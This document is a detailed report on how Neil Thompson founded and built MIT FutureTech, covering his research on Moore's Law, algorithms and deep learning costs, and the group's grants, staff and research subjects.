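# How Neil Thompson founded and built MIT FutureTech

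## Neil Thompson's earlier career and the question he brought to MIT

MIT FutureTech is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that measures how fast computing and AI improve and how this affects the economy. Neil Thompson directs it from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). The group is also affiliated with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE), a research centre in the MIT Sloan School of Management.

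### Degrees, early jobs and the move to CSAIL

Thompson took his first degrees at Queen's University in Canada. His current biography, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Neil Thompson*, lists the subjects as physics, economics and international development; an older page, MIT CSAIL's *Neil Thompson*, omits economics. He then took a master's in economics at the London School of Economics, followed by a doctorate in business and public policy and master's degrees in computer science and statistics at the University of California, Berkeley.

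Before his academic career, Thompson worked for Lawrence Livermore (a US nuclear-weapons laboratory), the consultancy Bain and Company, the United Nations, the World Bank and the Canadian Parliament. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy also lists the chip-maker AMD. The biographies do not date these jobs, but the MIT CSAIL page gives dates for some of his awards. He became a Chevening Scholar in 2003 (the scholarship pays for study in Britain, which fits the London degree), won a Bain prize in 2007 for his team's work for a client, and held a Robert Noyce Fellowship in 2012. MIT Sloan's *Neil Thompson* page has three papers dated 2012, two of them about a change in chip design and its effect on firms.

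After Berkeley he became an assistant professor of Technological Innovation, Entrepreneurship, and Strategic Management at MIT Sloan (Innovation Growth Lab, *Neil Thompson*), where he co-directed the Experimental Innovation Lab, or X-Lab. His research in these years extended beyond computing, and a 2017 working paper with Douglas Hanley reports a randomised trial of Wikipedia's influence on science. He also held a visiting professorship at Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science. In February 2019 *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*, on the trade site The Next Platform, described him as a research scientist at CSAIL and a visiting professor at Harvard, so by then he had moved from the business school faculty to the computer science laboratory.

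### Moore's Law and the break of 2004–2005

In the Berkeley papers and most of his later work, Thompson studied what happens to the economy when computers stop getting faster at the old rate. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would grow exponentially, and for half a century it doubled about every two years. People came to use "Moore's Law" for all improvement in computing. In an interview with James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, *The End of Moore's Law and the Future of Computers* (2022), Thompson separated the two meanings, explaining that the number of transistors kept rising after 2004 but chip speed did not.

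Smaller transistors let more fit on a chip, but the chip's speed depended on heat. A processor works in steps timed by a clock, every step produces heat, and too much heat melts the chip. For decades smaller transistors also ran cooler, for reasons set out in slides from the National Research Council (2011). If a transistor's size and voltage both shrink by a factor of α, the power each circuit uses falls by a factor of α², even at a faster clock. Since α² times as many circuits now fit in the same area, the heat per square millimetre stays constant. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

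The supply voltage could not keep falling. It has to be at least three times a transistor's threshold voltage, and the threshold has to be at least 200 to 300 millivolts for the transistor to work as a good switch, so the minimum supply voltage is between 0.6 and 0.9 volts. Near that minimum, running the clock faster made the chip hotter. Clocks ran at about 3 gigahertz (three billion steps a second) in 2004–2005, and they still ran at about that speed when Thompson gave his interview in July 2022. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip.

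Thompson put the peak rate of improvement at 52% a year, which doubles performance in about 20 months. He put the recent rate, by one measure, at 3.5%, at which doubling takes about 20 years.

### What a sudden change can measure

Thompson cited an estimate that information technology accounts for about a third of all growth in labour productivity since the 1970s. But the effect of Moore's Law is hard to isolate because the trend was so steady. If chips improve by half every year for everyone, their contribution to a firm's output rises smoothly, and so do the contributions of better management and better schooling. No statistical method can separate these contributions using only the shape of their combined trend.

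A bend in one of the lines changes that, because the economist can look for a matching bend in productivity. But other things also happened to firms in 2004 and 2005, so timing alone is not enough to identify the cause. Thompson needed firms that the bend affected unequally, and he found them through their software. A program that runs as a single sequence of instructions can use only one core. If a share *p* of the work can be split among *n* cores, the whole job runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*) times as fast. On a four-core chip, a program that can split 95% of its work runs about 3.5 times as fast, and one that can split half runs 1.6 times as fast. Before the bend, both would have gained equally from a faster clock.

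One of the 2012 papers therefore measures "firm software parallelism", or how well a firm's software suits multicore chips. In its simplest form, the comparison takes the change in productivity growth after the break among firms with unsuitable software and subtracts the same change among firms with suitable software. This removes the effect of anything that affected all firms equally. It matters that the switch was a surprise, because firms that expected it might have rewritten their programs in advance, and the two groups would then differ in foresight as well as in software.

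The released summary, *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), reports that firms whose software was poorly suited to the change were "much less advantaged" by later improvements in chips. In the interview, Thompson said that "a whole bunch of firms" were hurt and that their productivity rose more slowly. Neither source gives a figure for the loss. The design measures how far one group fell behind the other, not how much both gained from Moore's Law. It also assumes that the two groups would have kept pace with each other if clock speeds had continued to rise. That is uncertain, because firms with highly parallel software may well have been more technically able. Still, the design provides some evidence about a trend that had offered almost none. Thompson told Pethokoukis that economists may have "systematically" underestimated the effect, and that his group was working on better estimates.

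### Computers as a general-purpose technology

Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, then a graduate student at RWTH Aachen University, developed the argument that if ordinary processors stop improving, their users have a reason to switch away from them. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019) starts from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's idea that a general-purpose technology improves steadily and finds uses across the whole economy, with adoption and improvement reinforcing each other. Early computers were so expensive that only a few valuable applications, such as military and space work, could justify them. As chip-makers invested, performance rose and prices fell, so more industries bought computers, and the revenue funded further investment.

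The alternative to buying general processors was always to design a chip for one job. Such a chip does that job better, but it costs a lot to design and has few buyers. Thompson compared the general processor to a Swiss Army knife and the specialised chip to a screwdriver. For decades, the choice was between a specialised chip now and a vastly better general processor in four years. When general processors were getting 52% faster each year, a four-year wait brought one more than five times as fast, whereas at 3.5% a year the same wait brings one 15% faster.

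The Next Platform reported that, in the pair's model, this lowered the speedup a specialised chip needs to be worthwhile. For an application with a market of about 83,000 processors, the chip had to be 100 times as fast in 2000–2004 but only twice as fast in 2008–2013. The model also includes the cost of rewriting software for the new chip, at $11 per line of code. A million-line program would cost $11 million to rewrite, or roughly $130 for each of the 83,000 processors. A firm that has paid this has little reason to pay again to switch back, so each departure shrinks the market that finances general processors and the cycle runs in reverse.

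When the argument appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) warned of a split between "fast lane" applications, which get powerful specialised chips, and "slow lane" ones, which stay on general processors whose progress fades. Thompson gave Google, Amazon and Tesla, which all design their own chips, as examples of the move away from general processors. He also noted that a leading-edge chip factory costs $20 billion or more, and that the number of companies at the frontier had fallen from 25 to three.

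Thompson argued that specialisation does not replace what Moore's Law supplied, because most of the gain comes once. Nvidia had reported about a hundredfold improvement from specialisation, but chips improving at 52% a year would have matched that in 11 years and kept improving. He expected quantum computers, too, to handle a subset of problems alongside ordinary computers. His thesis is probably weakest on how much computing will benefit from specialised chips. AI chips now have a huge market, and their sales pay for better AI chips, which looks much like the old cycle in which sales of general-purpose processors paid for better ones.

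### Gains from software, algorithms and hardware design

Thompson also responded to the slowdown in a paper with six CSAIL colleagues. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), published in *Science* that June, reversed the title of a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman foresaw machines built from parts a few atoms across. Feynman's "bottom" referred to miniaturisation, while the paper's "top" refers to the software, algorithms and chip architecture that sit above the transistor.

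Their main example is multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Every entry of the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 137 billion operations in all. The team ran it on one 18-core computer and changed only the program, which made it 62,806 times as fast in total. The article *How to restart Moore's law programmatically* reprints the measurements, and Mytton gives the same total in *Paper notes*.

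| Version of the program | Seconds | Gain over the version before | Gain over Python | Share of the chip's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552.48 | – | 1 | 0.00% |
| Java | 2,372.68 | 10.8 | 11 | 0.01% |
| C | 542.67 | 4.4 | 47 | 0.03% |
| Parallel loops | 69.80 | 7.8 | 366 | 0.24% |
| Divide and conquer | 3.80 | 18.4 | 6,727 | 4.33% |
| Vectorisation | 1.10 | 3.5 | 23,224 | 14.96% |
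| Special vector instructions | 0.41 | 2.7 | 62,806 | 40.45% |

Python is slow here because another program, the interpreter, has to process each instruction as it comes. A C compiler translates the whole program into machine code beforehand. Parallel loops spread the work over all 18 cores but make the program only 7.8 times faster, in large part because the cores have to wait for data. The next step avoids that wait by cutting the tables into blocks that fit in the chip's fast local memory. Vectorisation applies one instruction to several numbers at once, and in the last version the programmers chose those instructions by hand. Together, these changes cut the running time from seven hours to less than half a second on the same hardware.

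The example makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Matrix multiplication is among the most regular and easily divided computations, and a Python programmer with large matrices would normally call a library that already runs fast compiled code. Mytton had a related doubt, asking how many of the algorithms that computer scientists publish are ever used in the applications most programmers write.

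For everyday software the better illustration is the one in MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*. Programmers save time by adapting existing code to a new purpose, for example by using a full speech recogniser to detect only "yes" and "no". If each such shortcut is 80% as efficient as a custom program, twenty of them stacked up leave the code about 100 times slower than it could be. (The exact figure is 87.)

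Leiserson and colleagues expected gains at the top to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns, and did not promise a new Moore's Law. In *Software Engineering Can Save Us From the End of Moore's Law*, a guest article for IEEE Spectrum, Leiserson, Tao Schardl and Thompson added that a company may not learn whether the effort is worthwhile until its programmers have put a lot of time into it. Google and Amazon can take that risk because a small saving across their data centres is worth a lot of money. The computer architect John Hennessy (2020) used a rounded version of the matrix example in a lecture (50 × 7 × 20 × 9 = 63,000). He told chip designers that their only remaining path was hardware that does a few tasks extremely well, which is close to what Thompson and Spanuth had concluded.

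### The computational limits of deep learning

A month after the *Science* paper, Thompson applied the question to AI. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had advanced by using rapidly growing amounts of compute. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) asked how long that could last. The IDE and the Korean government funded the work.

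The paper begins with a theoretical minimum for the compute needed to train a neural network. Neural networks work well when they have more adjustable parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the number of examples, *n*. Training compute depends on parameters multiplied by examples, so it grows as *n*². According to statistical theory, the error can fall no faster than 1/√*n*, so halving it takes at least four times the data and 16 times the compute. If performance is defined as the inverse of the error, compute rises at least as the fourth power of performance.

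A simulation shows that the flexibility requires more data and computing. Only ten of the 1,000 candidate variables mattered. A model restricted to those ten needed 15 observations, while a model with all 1,000 needed 1,500 to do as well. Regularisation, a penalty that pushes the coefficients of useless variables towards zero, cut the 1,500 to 175, but it reduced the computing needed by much less.

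To see how much compute progress had taken in practice, the team examined 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, named-entity recognition (finding names in text) and machine translation. Many reported nothing about compute, so the team used two partial measures: the operations in a single pass through the network, and the "hardware burden", meaning the number of processors times their speed times the training time. On ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, compute by the first measure rose as the ninth power of the factor by which error fell (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9), so halving the error would take about 500 times the compute. By the second measure, it rose as roughly the fourteenth power for ImageNet and around the fiftieth power for object detection, named-entity recognition and translation.

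The cost projections follow from these exponents. In 2020 the best ImageNet systems had an error of 11.5% and cost about a million dollars to train. Reducing the error to 5% would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion, and reducing it to 1% would cost 10²⁰ dollars. These estimates come from the more optimistic of two curves. The other, an exponential, fitted the data about equally well but put the cost of reaching 5% at 10¹⁹ dollars, so the projections were very uncertain. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that deep learning would have to become dramatically more efficient or give way to other methods, and that the limits would "soon be constraining".

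The independent writer gwern criticized the paper within days, on the Alignment Forum page *[Preprint] The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. Gwern objected that Thompson and colleagues had ignored controlled experiments, in which other researchers enlarged one fixed design and measured the result, "in favor of grabbing random datapoints from the overall literature". Gwern also said the carbon estimates left out whatever the trained networks replace. A commenter later pointed out that the paper did cite the scaling work. Gwern replied that the citations were added in a July 2022 revision, two years after the criticism, and granted that the revised version at least tried to defend its different approach. That revision is the closest thing to a reply from Thompson and colleagues. Gwern was right about the citations, since the 2020 reference list lacks the scaling-law study that Jared Kaplan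 and colleagues at OpenAI had published that January.

The omission probably affected the numbers too. Published models differ in design, tuning and age as well as in compute, and rough estimates of compute flatten the fitted line between compute and error. A flatter line means a higher exponent and a higher projected cost. Consistent with this, the exponent for ImageNet was higher when measured with hardware burden, which the paper calls the less precise measure. But Thompson wanted to know how a whole field had progressed, and a controlled experiment on one design does not show that.

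Later results were better than the projection. On MS COCO, the object-detection test, the lowest error in 2020 was 46.7%, and the optimistic curve put the cost of reaching 30% at 10¹⁵ dollars. By 2023 a detector called Co-DETR had reduced the error to 34%. The paper's curve put the cost of that at more than a trillion dollars, far more than anyone spent. One reason for the gap is that the cost projections hold methods fixed, although the paper also estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2,000-fold over a decade.

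Compute also did not run out as a source of progress. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model over 100 times the size of its predecessor, seven weeks before Gwern's comment, and two years later Gwern judged in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the case for scaling had held up. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* also disputes that slowing chip improvement means AI will stall. Developers found the money and efficiency gains to continue, and deep learning remains the dominant method. The 2020 paper was right that progress along the old lines would be ruinously expensive, but it was wrong about how soon the expense would limit progress.

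In 2022 Thompson told Pethokoukis about a supermarket that had used deep learning to predict demand for its products. The forecasts improved, but for many products, running the model cost more than the benefit it brought. FutureTech later made the same comparison across whole occupations in its studies of automation.

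## The founding of the group, its mission and its place at MIT

### Three dates for the start

Sources give different dates for the start of FutureTech. According to Thompson's IDE biography, he founded it in 2019. The Indian broadcaster NDTV (2025) reports that he began directing it in May 2021. MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project* reports that he would launch it with a $13 million grant dated March 2022. These dates can all be right if they refer to different events.

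In 2019 the group was probably just Thompson's own team. He was already a research scientist at CSAIL, and the course directory Coursalytics, a weak source, lists 2019 as the year he took a similar post at IDE. If that is right, 2019 was the first year he worked at both of the group's present homes, which would explain the date. He had collaborators by 2020, when the deep-learning paper came out and two more studies, on algorithms and on computing power, were in draft.

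Only NDTV dates FutureTech's start to May 2021, in a profile that reads like a summary of Thompson's CV. That date would mean FutureTech was already a named project with a director, but if the name existed then, Thompson made little public use of it. His September 2021 paper on algorithms lists his affiliations as CSAIL and IDE and does not mention FutureTech. In summer 2022, Zewe (2022) still wrote only of "his research group" in *MIT Expert on Powerful Computers and Innovation*, an interview for MIT's news office.

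The best-documented founding date is 2022, since both the funder and CSAIL recorded that year's events. That year the group also got a public name, a launch event and enough money to hire. The 2019 date still matters for reading the group's account of itself, because a count that starts in 2019 includes work from before the launch. For example, MIT FutureTech's news page lists the 2020 *Science* paper.

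### The first grant

In November 2020 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommended a grant of $275,344 for Thompson's research at MIT. That amount appears in *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research* (2020), published by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy lists the same grant as $550,688 and notes that it updated the amount in October 2021. The new figure is exactly double the old one, which suggests a second payment on the same terms.

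The money was for three projects:

- **Algorithms and growth.** Thompson was to study how improvements in algorithms affect economic growth. He and a student were already measuring the improvements, but not what they did for the economy.
- **Data on machine learning.** The team was to record how well machine-learning methods perform and how much compute they use. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* had run short of exactly this, because so many papers left out their compute.
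- **Cost models.** The team was to estimate what a deep-learning project costs, which a firm needs to know before it can tell whether better predictions are worth paying for.

Open Philanthropy made the grant under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and Luke Muehlhauser investigated it for the organisation. The funder probably wanted good estimates of how fast advanced AI will improve and what it will cost, which are useful to anyone worried about the technology. None of the projects is about making AI safe.

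### How fast algorithms improve

In 2010 a council of scientific advisers to the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had done more for performance than faster processors. Its data came from one kind of problem, solving linear equations and similar systems. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Thompson and Yash Sherry, a visiting student at MIT, set out to check the claim across computer science.

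They compared the courses at 20 leading universities to find 11 main subfields, then took one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. From these books and 1,137 research papers they assembled 113 "families", each a set of algorithms that solve the same problem exactly.

The measure of progress is how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. One family finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, in 1977, took about *n*³ steps. Within two years there were methods that took *n*² and then *n* log *n*, and in 1982 Kadane found one that takes about *n*. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillion times fewer steps than in 1977. To compare families with each other and with hardware, Sherry and Thompson turned each total into a yearly rate:

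yearly improvement = (old steps / new steps)^(1/*t*) − 1

where *t* is the number of years. A millionfold gain over 40 years, for instance, comes to about 41% a year. The hardware rate came from SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed.

| Problem size (*n*) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
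| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Problem size matters because a better algorithm saves a larger share of the work on a larger problem. Going from *n* steps to log *n* halves the work when *n* is 4 and quarters it when *n* is 16. The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion. Just under half of the families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because someone found a practical method for a problem that had been too slow to solve by brute force. The president's advisers were therefore right about only a minority of algorithms.

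Counting steps this way ignores constant factors, so an algorithm can look better in theory but be useless in practice, as the fastest known methods for multiplying matrices are. Sherry and Thompson therefore reconstructed fuller step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found almost the same gains. This answers the concern well for those families, though they concede that the others may be worse.

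A bigger limitation is that the study covers only exact algorithms, so it leaves out approximate methods such as neural network training. Sherry and Thompson suggest that better algorithms have mattered a lot in machine learning because its datasets are so large, but they cannot test this with their data.

The November 2020 grant did not obviously pay for this paper. Its acknowledgements name the Tides Foundation and IDE, and so does MIT News.

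### The 2022 grant and the value of computing power

A grant in March 2022 changed the scale of the work. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)* lists it as $13,277,348 over four years, or about $3.3 million a year. The total is 24 times the first grant, even after that grant was doubled. Open Philanthropy wrote that Thompson would use the money "to hire new staff and expand his lab work", so the funder thought he already had a lab.

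Three months later, Thompson published *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) with two research assistants, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso. Economists usually measure computing by what firms spend on it, but a dollar buys far more computing each year, so the team measured the amount of computing directly. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and estimated how much performance rose with each tenfold increase in computing.

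| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Observations | Variation that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points (a rating of playing strength) | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

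In every field, computing power has to multiply for performance to rise by a fixed amount. In chess, if each player has ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million, which takes 100 times the computing. Doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing. The US weather agency increased its computing power almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, and the average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Moore's Law made such increases in computing affordable, and without it, ten times the computing costs closer to ten times the money.

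The percentages in the last column are less reliable than they look. Computing power, performance and the quality of the programs all rose for decades, so a simple fit attributes to computing the effects of anything else that rose alongside it. The paper cites a test in which a modern chess program would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, years before IBM's Deep Blue reached that level on a supercomputer. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's estimate that only 12% of the variation in chess performance came from other sources, such as better algorithms.

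An appendix has a stricter test, which compares changes from one observation to the next instead of overall trends. The gain for chess falls to 93 points, and computing power then explains only 3% of the variation. BP's gain drops by about half. Go's gain remains large, at 209 points. For weather, the effect is clear for forecasts three days ahead but not four to seven. The paper notes that the test is harsh because programmers need time to make use of a new machine.

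Thompson's main defence is that the users run experiments. He told Zewe in an interview that weather forecasters first check whether running a model for twice as long improves the forecast, and only then buy a computer fast enough to do it in time. These tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they do not show how much of the historical improvement came from it. Some of the results also rest on little data. The team found five usable figures for computing power in about 200 papers on protein folding, and the oil result relies on BP alone because the team dropped three other companies for poor or missing data.

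The paper lists no funder. Sherry and Thompson cite a 2020 draft of it, so the 2022 grant cannot have paid for the original research. Both studies are better read as part of the track record Thompson could show a funder than as products of the grant.

### The launch workshop

FutureTech launched publicly with the Workshop on the Computational Foundations of Prosperity, held on 30 September and 1 October 2022. CSAIL announced that the workshop aimed to build a community across disciplines and lay out a shared research agenda, and that further seminars and conferences would follow. The group added in its notice that the workshop would look at recent changes in computing that overturn old assumptions. Neither notice lists the speakers or a programme.

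MIT CSAIL's *The Technological Foundations of Prosperity Symposium* explains the reasoning behind it more clearly. This is an undated listing for an event with almost the same title and purpose, and possibly the same one. Different methods and separate buildings divide economists and computer scientists, as they do many disciplines. Computer science has an extra barrier because engineers build computers in layers, and each layer hides the details of the one below. A programmer doesn't need to know how the chip works, and an economist could study IT spending without understanding the software or the chip.

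That worked while chips improved steadily. Now engineers who want more speed have to work across the layers, as Thompson and his CSAIL colleagues did when they fitted their matrix program to the chip's local memory. Economists who look only at spending will miss where the gains come from.

Thompson gave a more personal account in a public interview, transcribed in Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026). During his doctorate, he noticed that the details of a technology matter a lot for how it will develop, and he did not want to do economics that could describe AI today but not look ahead. He also sees people make the opposite mistake: impressed by a system, they assume it will soon be everywhere and forget what economics teaches about adoption. He said the group was about half economists and half computer scientists and engineers.

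### Two homes and a research scientist in charge

The group belongs to both CSAIL and IDE because it mixes disciplines. CSAIL is MIT's main laboratory for computer science, and MIT CSAIL's *FutureTech Research Group* lists FutureTech among the lab's research groups. IDE is part of the business school and studies how digital technology affects firms, jobs and the economy. If the group belonged to only one of them, either its economists or its computer scientists would have few colleagues in their field.

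In one MIT job notice, for example, the group sought a research assistant in economics to study how AI affects firms' productivity and competition. The assistant would have a primary appointment at MIT Sloan and a secondary one at CSAIL, and would report to the economist Matthias Mertens. The work called for experience with detailed data on firms and their workers, such as confidential census records, and an interest in working alongside engineers.

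Thompson also co-leads CSAIL's Supertech group with Charles Leiserson and Tao Schardl, according to Woods in *Adapting to the Slowing Rate of Technological Improvement*. Leiserson and Schardl worked with him on the *Science* paper. Sherry and Thompson thank the Supertech group for its advice on algorithms.

Thompson runs FutureTech as a principal research scientist, a senior post on MIT's research staff, rather than as a professor. A tenured professor has a permanent job and normally teaches. Research scientists have more time for research, but they usually depend on outside grants for their own salaries as well as their staff's, so the next grant matters much more. The assistant's job was for one year, with any extension dependent on performance, funding and the department's needs. The four years of funding guaranteed in 2022 enlarged the team and let Thompson plan beyond the next application,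 though only until 2026. It also tied the group's growth closely to one funder.

### The mission in 2022 and now

In 2022 the group aimed to understand "trends in computing that create opportunities for (or pose risks to)" continued economic growth. It planned to draw on computer science, economics and management, and hoped to advise policymakers, scientific funding bodies and leaders in computing. AI does not appear in the group's statement of these aims, although both grants were for research on "AI and computing".

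The later job notice covers AI as well as computing, and its research questions include what risks AI poses and how to mitigate them. They also include whether AI progress *should* speed up or slow down. This goes well beyond the 2022 wording, which mentioned only risks to growth.

MIT FutureTech now says its purpose is to identify the main trends "driving progress in computing and AI" and to study how they support science and prosperity. Since its 2022 statement, the group has added AI by name, scientific progress as a separate outcome, and business decisions as something it hopes to inform. It has dropped the word "risks" from the statement but still studies risks. In June 2026, IDE listed a FutureTech survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI.

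## Money, staff and research teams since the launch

### Four grants and several smaller funders

Open Philanthropy lists four grants for Thompson's research, all from its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The largest was $13.3 million, in March 2022.

| Grant | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $550,688 | not stated | – |
| March 2022 | $13,277,348 | four years | $3.32 million |
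| July 2023 | $2,911,324 | four years | $0.73 million |
| 2025 | $3,600,000 | not stated | – |
| Total | $20,339,360 | | |

Open Philanthropy described the purpose of its 2022, 2023 and 2025 funding as "modeling the trends and impacts of AI and computing", which is broad enough to cover almost everything the group has taken up since 2022. It called the 2025 money a gift, and gifts to universities usually carry fewer conditions than grants.

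According to Thompson's IDE biography, the group has received over $25 million in funding since 2019. If Open Philanthropy gave only the four grants, it provided at most about 81% of that total, and other funders provided at least $4.7 million.

MIT FutureTech's *About* page lists the other funders, without amounts, as the National Science Foundation, the consultancy Accenture, IBM, the MIT-Air Force AI Accelerator and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. *Positions at MITFutureTech*, a job notice (Slattery, 2023), also listed Microsoft, which the group's page now omits.

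Thompson's biography has a separate list of "research partners": Google, IBM, Amazon, Accenture, Microsoft and Los Alamos, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory. A partner may contribute data or staff time instead of money. IBM has given money, and Brian Goehring of its Institute for Business Value has also written papers with the group. Google, Amazon and Los Alamos appear only as partners, so they should not be counted as funders.

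### Who the 110 researchers are

The biography also says that FutureTech has over 110 researchers, without specifying who is counted, and that it is one of the largest research groups at MIT. The group's *Team* page listed 90 current members in April 2026, and their titles show that the core group is much smaller.

| Title | People |
|---|---|
| Director and heads of operations, AI and algorithms | 4 |
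| Research scientists | 7 |
| Postdocs | 5 |
| Other researchers and research assistants | 15 |
| Administration, partnerships and software | 7 |
| PhD and master's students | 9 |
| Professors, affiliates, fellows and visitors | 23 |
| Undergraduates | 20 |
| Total | 90 |

The 38 people in the first five rows have titles that suggest they are employed by the group. Many of the affiliates are professors elsewhere who work with the group on particular papers. Its AI risk project lists another 13 people, mostly outside collaborators, who are not on the main roster. Adding them brings the total to 103, so the figure of 110 probably includes students, affiliates and collaborators, and perhaps some people who joined after April.

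No similar count exists for earlier years, but the hiring gives some idea of the growth. In December 2023 Slattery advertised four postdoc posts at once, along with openings for operations staff and research assistants. Three more postdocs arrived in June and July 2025, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. They included Kazimier Smith, with a new doctorate from New York University, and Omeed Maghzian, with one from Harvard. The April 2026 roster listed Smith but not Maghzian. Some people have stayed much longer, including Shuning Ge, who was a research assistant on the 2022 study of computing power and is now one of the group's PhD students.

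FutureTech posted its job notices on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where many readers worry about AI risk and might accept a university salary to work on AI. Slattery told readers that the group was among Open Philanthropy's ten largest grantees in AI governance and global catastrophic risk. FutureTech offered its 2023 postdocs $70,000 a year, and a later notice offered $65,000 to $75,000 with the remark "MIT HR set these salaries, unfortunately".

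Each postdoc was to become a team leader who supervised younger students, which is probably the only way one director can run a group this large. Thompson also hired managers. In *MIT FutureTech are hiring for a Head of Operations role*, the group offered a salary between $97,150 and $162,640 for someone to manage the budget, recruitment and staff, and to help with grant applications. Tess Fagan now has that job, and Damian Saccocio coordinates strategic partnerships.

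### The end of the 2022 grant

If the 2022 grant began when Open Philanthropy recommended it, its four years ended around March 2026. Until then, the 2022 and 2023 grants together supplied about $4 million a year, 82% of it from the 2022 grant. The 2025 gift would replace the 2022 grant for about 13 months if spent at the same rate. Thompson may also have spent the earlier money more slowly than planned, which would delay the shortfall.

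If the 38 people with staff titles earned $70,000 on average, their salaries would total about $2.7 million a year before benefits and MIT's overheads. The 2023 grant provides about a quarter of that, and it runs out in 2027. Several smaller funders could each withdraw without much harm to the group, but if the main one did, Thompson would have to lay people off or quickly replace millions of dollars. Even the head of operations, who was in charge of the budget, was hired for a "one year term based on grant funding".

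As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy listed no gifts to FutureTech after the one in 2025, and there has been no clear sign of a renewal since. In April 2026, Google announced new money for outside research on AI and the economy at a forum it held with FutureTech, but its *Bringing people together at AI for the Economy Forum* does not name FutureTech as a recipient.

The group was still hiring in 2026, when its *Opportunities at FutureTech* page had 14 notices. One was for three postdocs on terms of one to three years, which a group about to run out of money would be unlikely to offer. Another was for a technical associate funded for one year, with an extension only if the funding is renewed. Thompson has probably found enough money to keep the group going, but not necessarily another commitment as large as the one in 2022.

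### The researchers and their subjects

Jayson Lynch is head of algorithms at FutureTech and continues the work that Thompson began with Yash Sherry. In March 2026, Lynch, Thompson and research assistant Hans Gundlach published a method for improving a language model's reasoning by having it play adversarial games against itself, so the group now develops AI methods as well as measuring them. Tamay Besiroglu, one of FutureTech's 58 listed alumni, worked on AI scaling there and co-founded Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks many of the same trends in compute and algorithms.

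Jonathan Rosenfeld, an early researcher on scaling laws (the regular way AI performance improves with more data and compute), is head of AI. In *MIT FutureTech are hiring a Postdoctoral Associate to work on AI Performance and Safety*, the group sought founding members of a Fundamental AI Group to work with him. They would run experiments on how good AI systems can get and whether anyone can predict, before training a system, that it will be safe. The 2026 version of the post replaces "Safety" in the title with "Predictability" and adds the question of whether individually safe agents can become unsafe as a swarm. This work is closer to technical safety research than any of the projects in the 2020 grant.

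**Hardware and robotics.** Emanuele Del Sozzo is FutureTech's research scientist for hardware. The group also wants a technical associate to study how chips and computer architectures have advanced and combine the results with economic analysis. Robotics is a newer subject. Language models learn from text that already exists on the internet, but someone has to generate a robot's training data physically, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the difficulty of a task such as picking up a cup. FutureTech wants a measure that matches the categories economists use for human work, so that it can estimate which jobs robots could do and when. Its robotics associate can use CSAIL's Living Lab, a mock home with a kitchen.

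Most of the group's economists work on automation and labour. Martin Fleming, a former chief economist of IBM, is a research scientist and has also written on the progress of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The group's roster lists Wensu Li as a research scientist, though IDE still lists Li as a postdoc. Matthias Mertens, whose work uses detailed records on firms, is also a research scientist. Danial Lashkari is an affiliate. Maja Svanberg has left the group but was still a co-author on a May 2026 paper about job displacement.

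FutureTech also announced in a news item on its website that Google's head of economic research had joined. This is almost certainly Guy Ben-Ishai, now a senior fellow. The Technology Policy Institute's podcast *Dr. Guy Ben-Ishai on the Economics of AI* (2023) introduced him as Google's head of economic policy research. He had earlier been chief economist for the New York State Attorney General's office and a principal at the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy.

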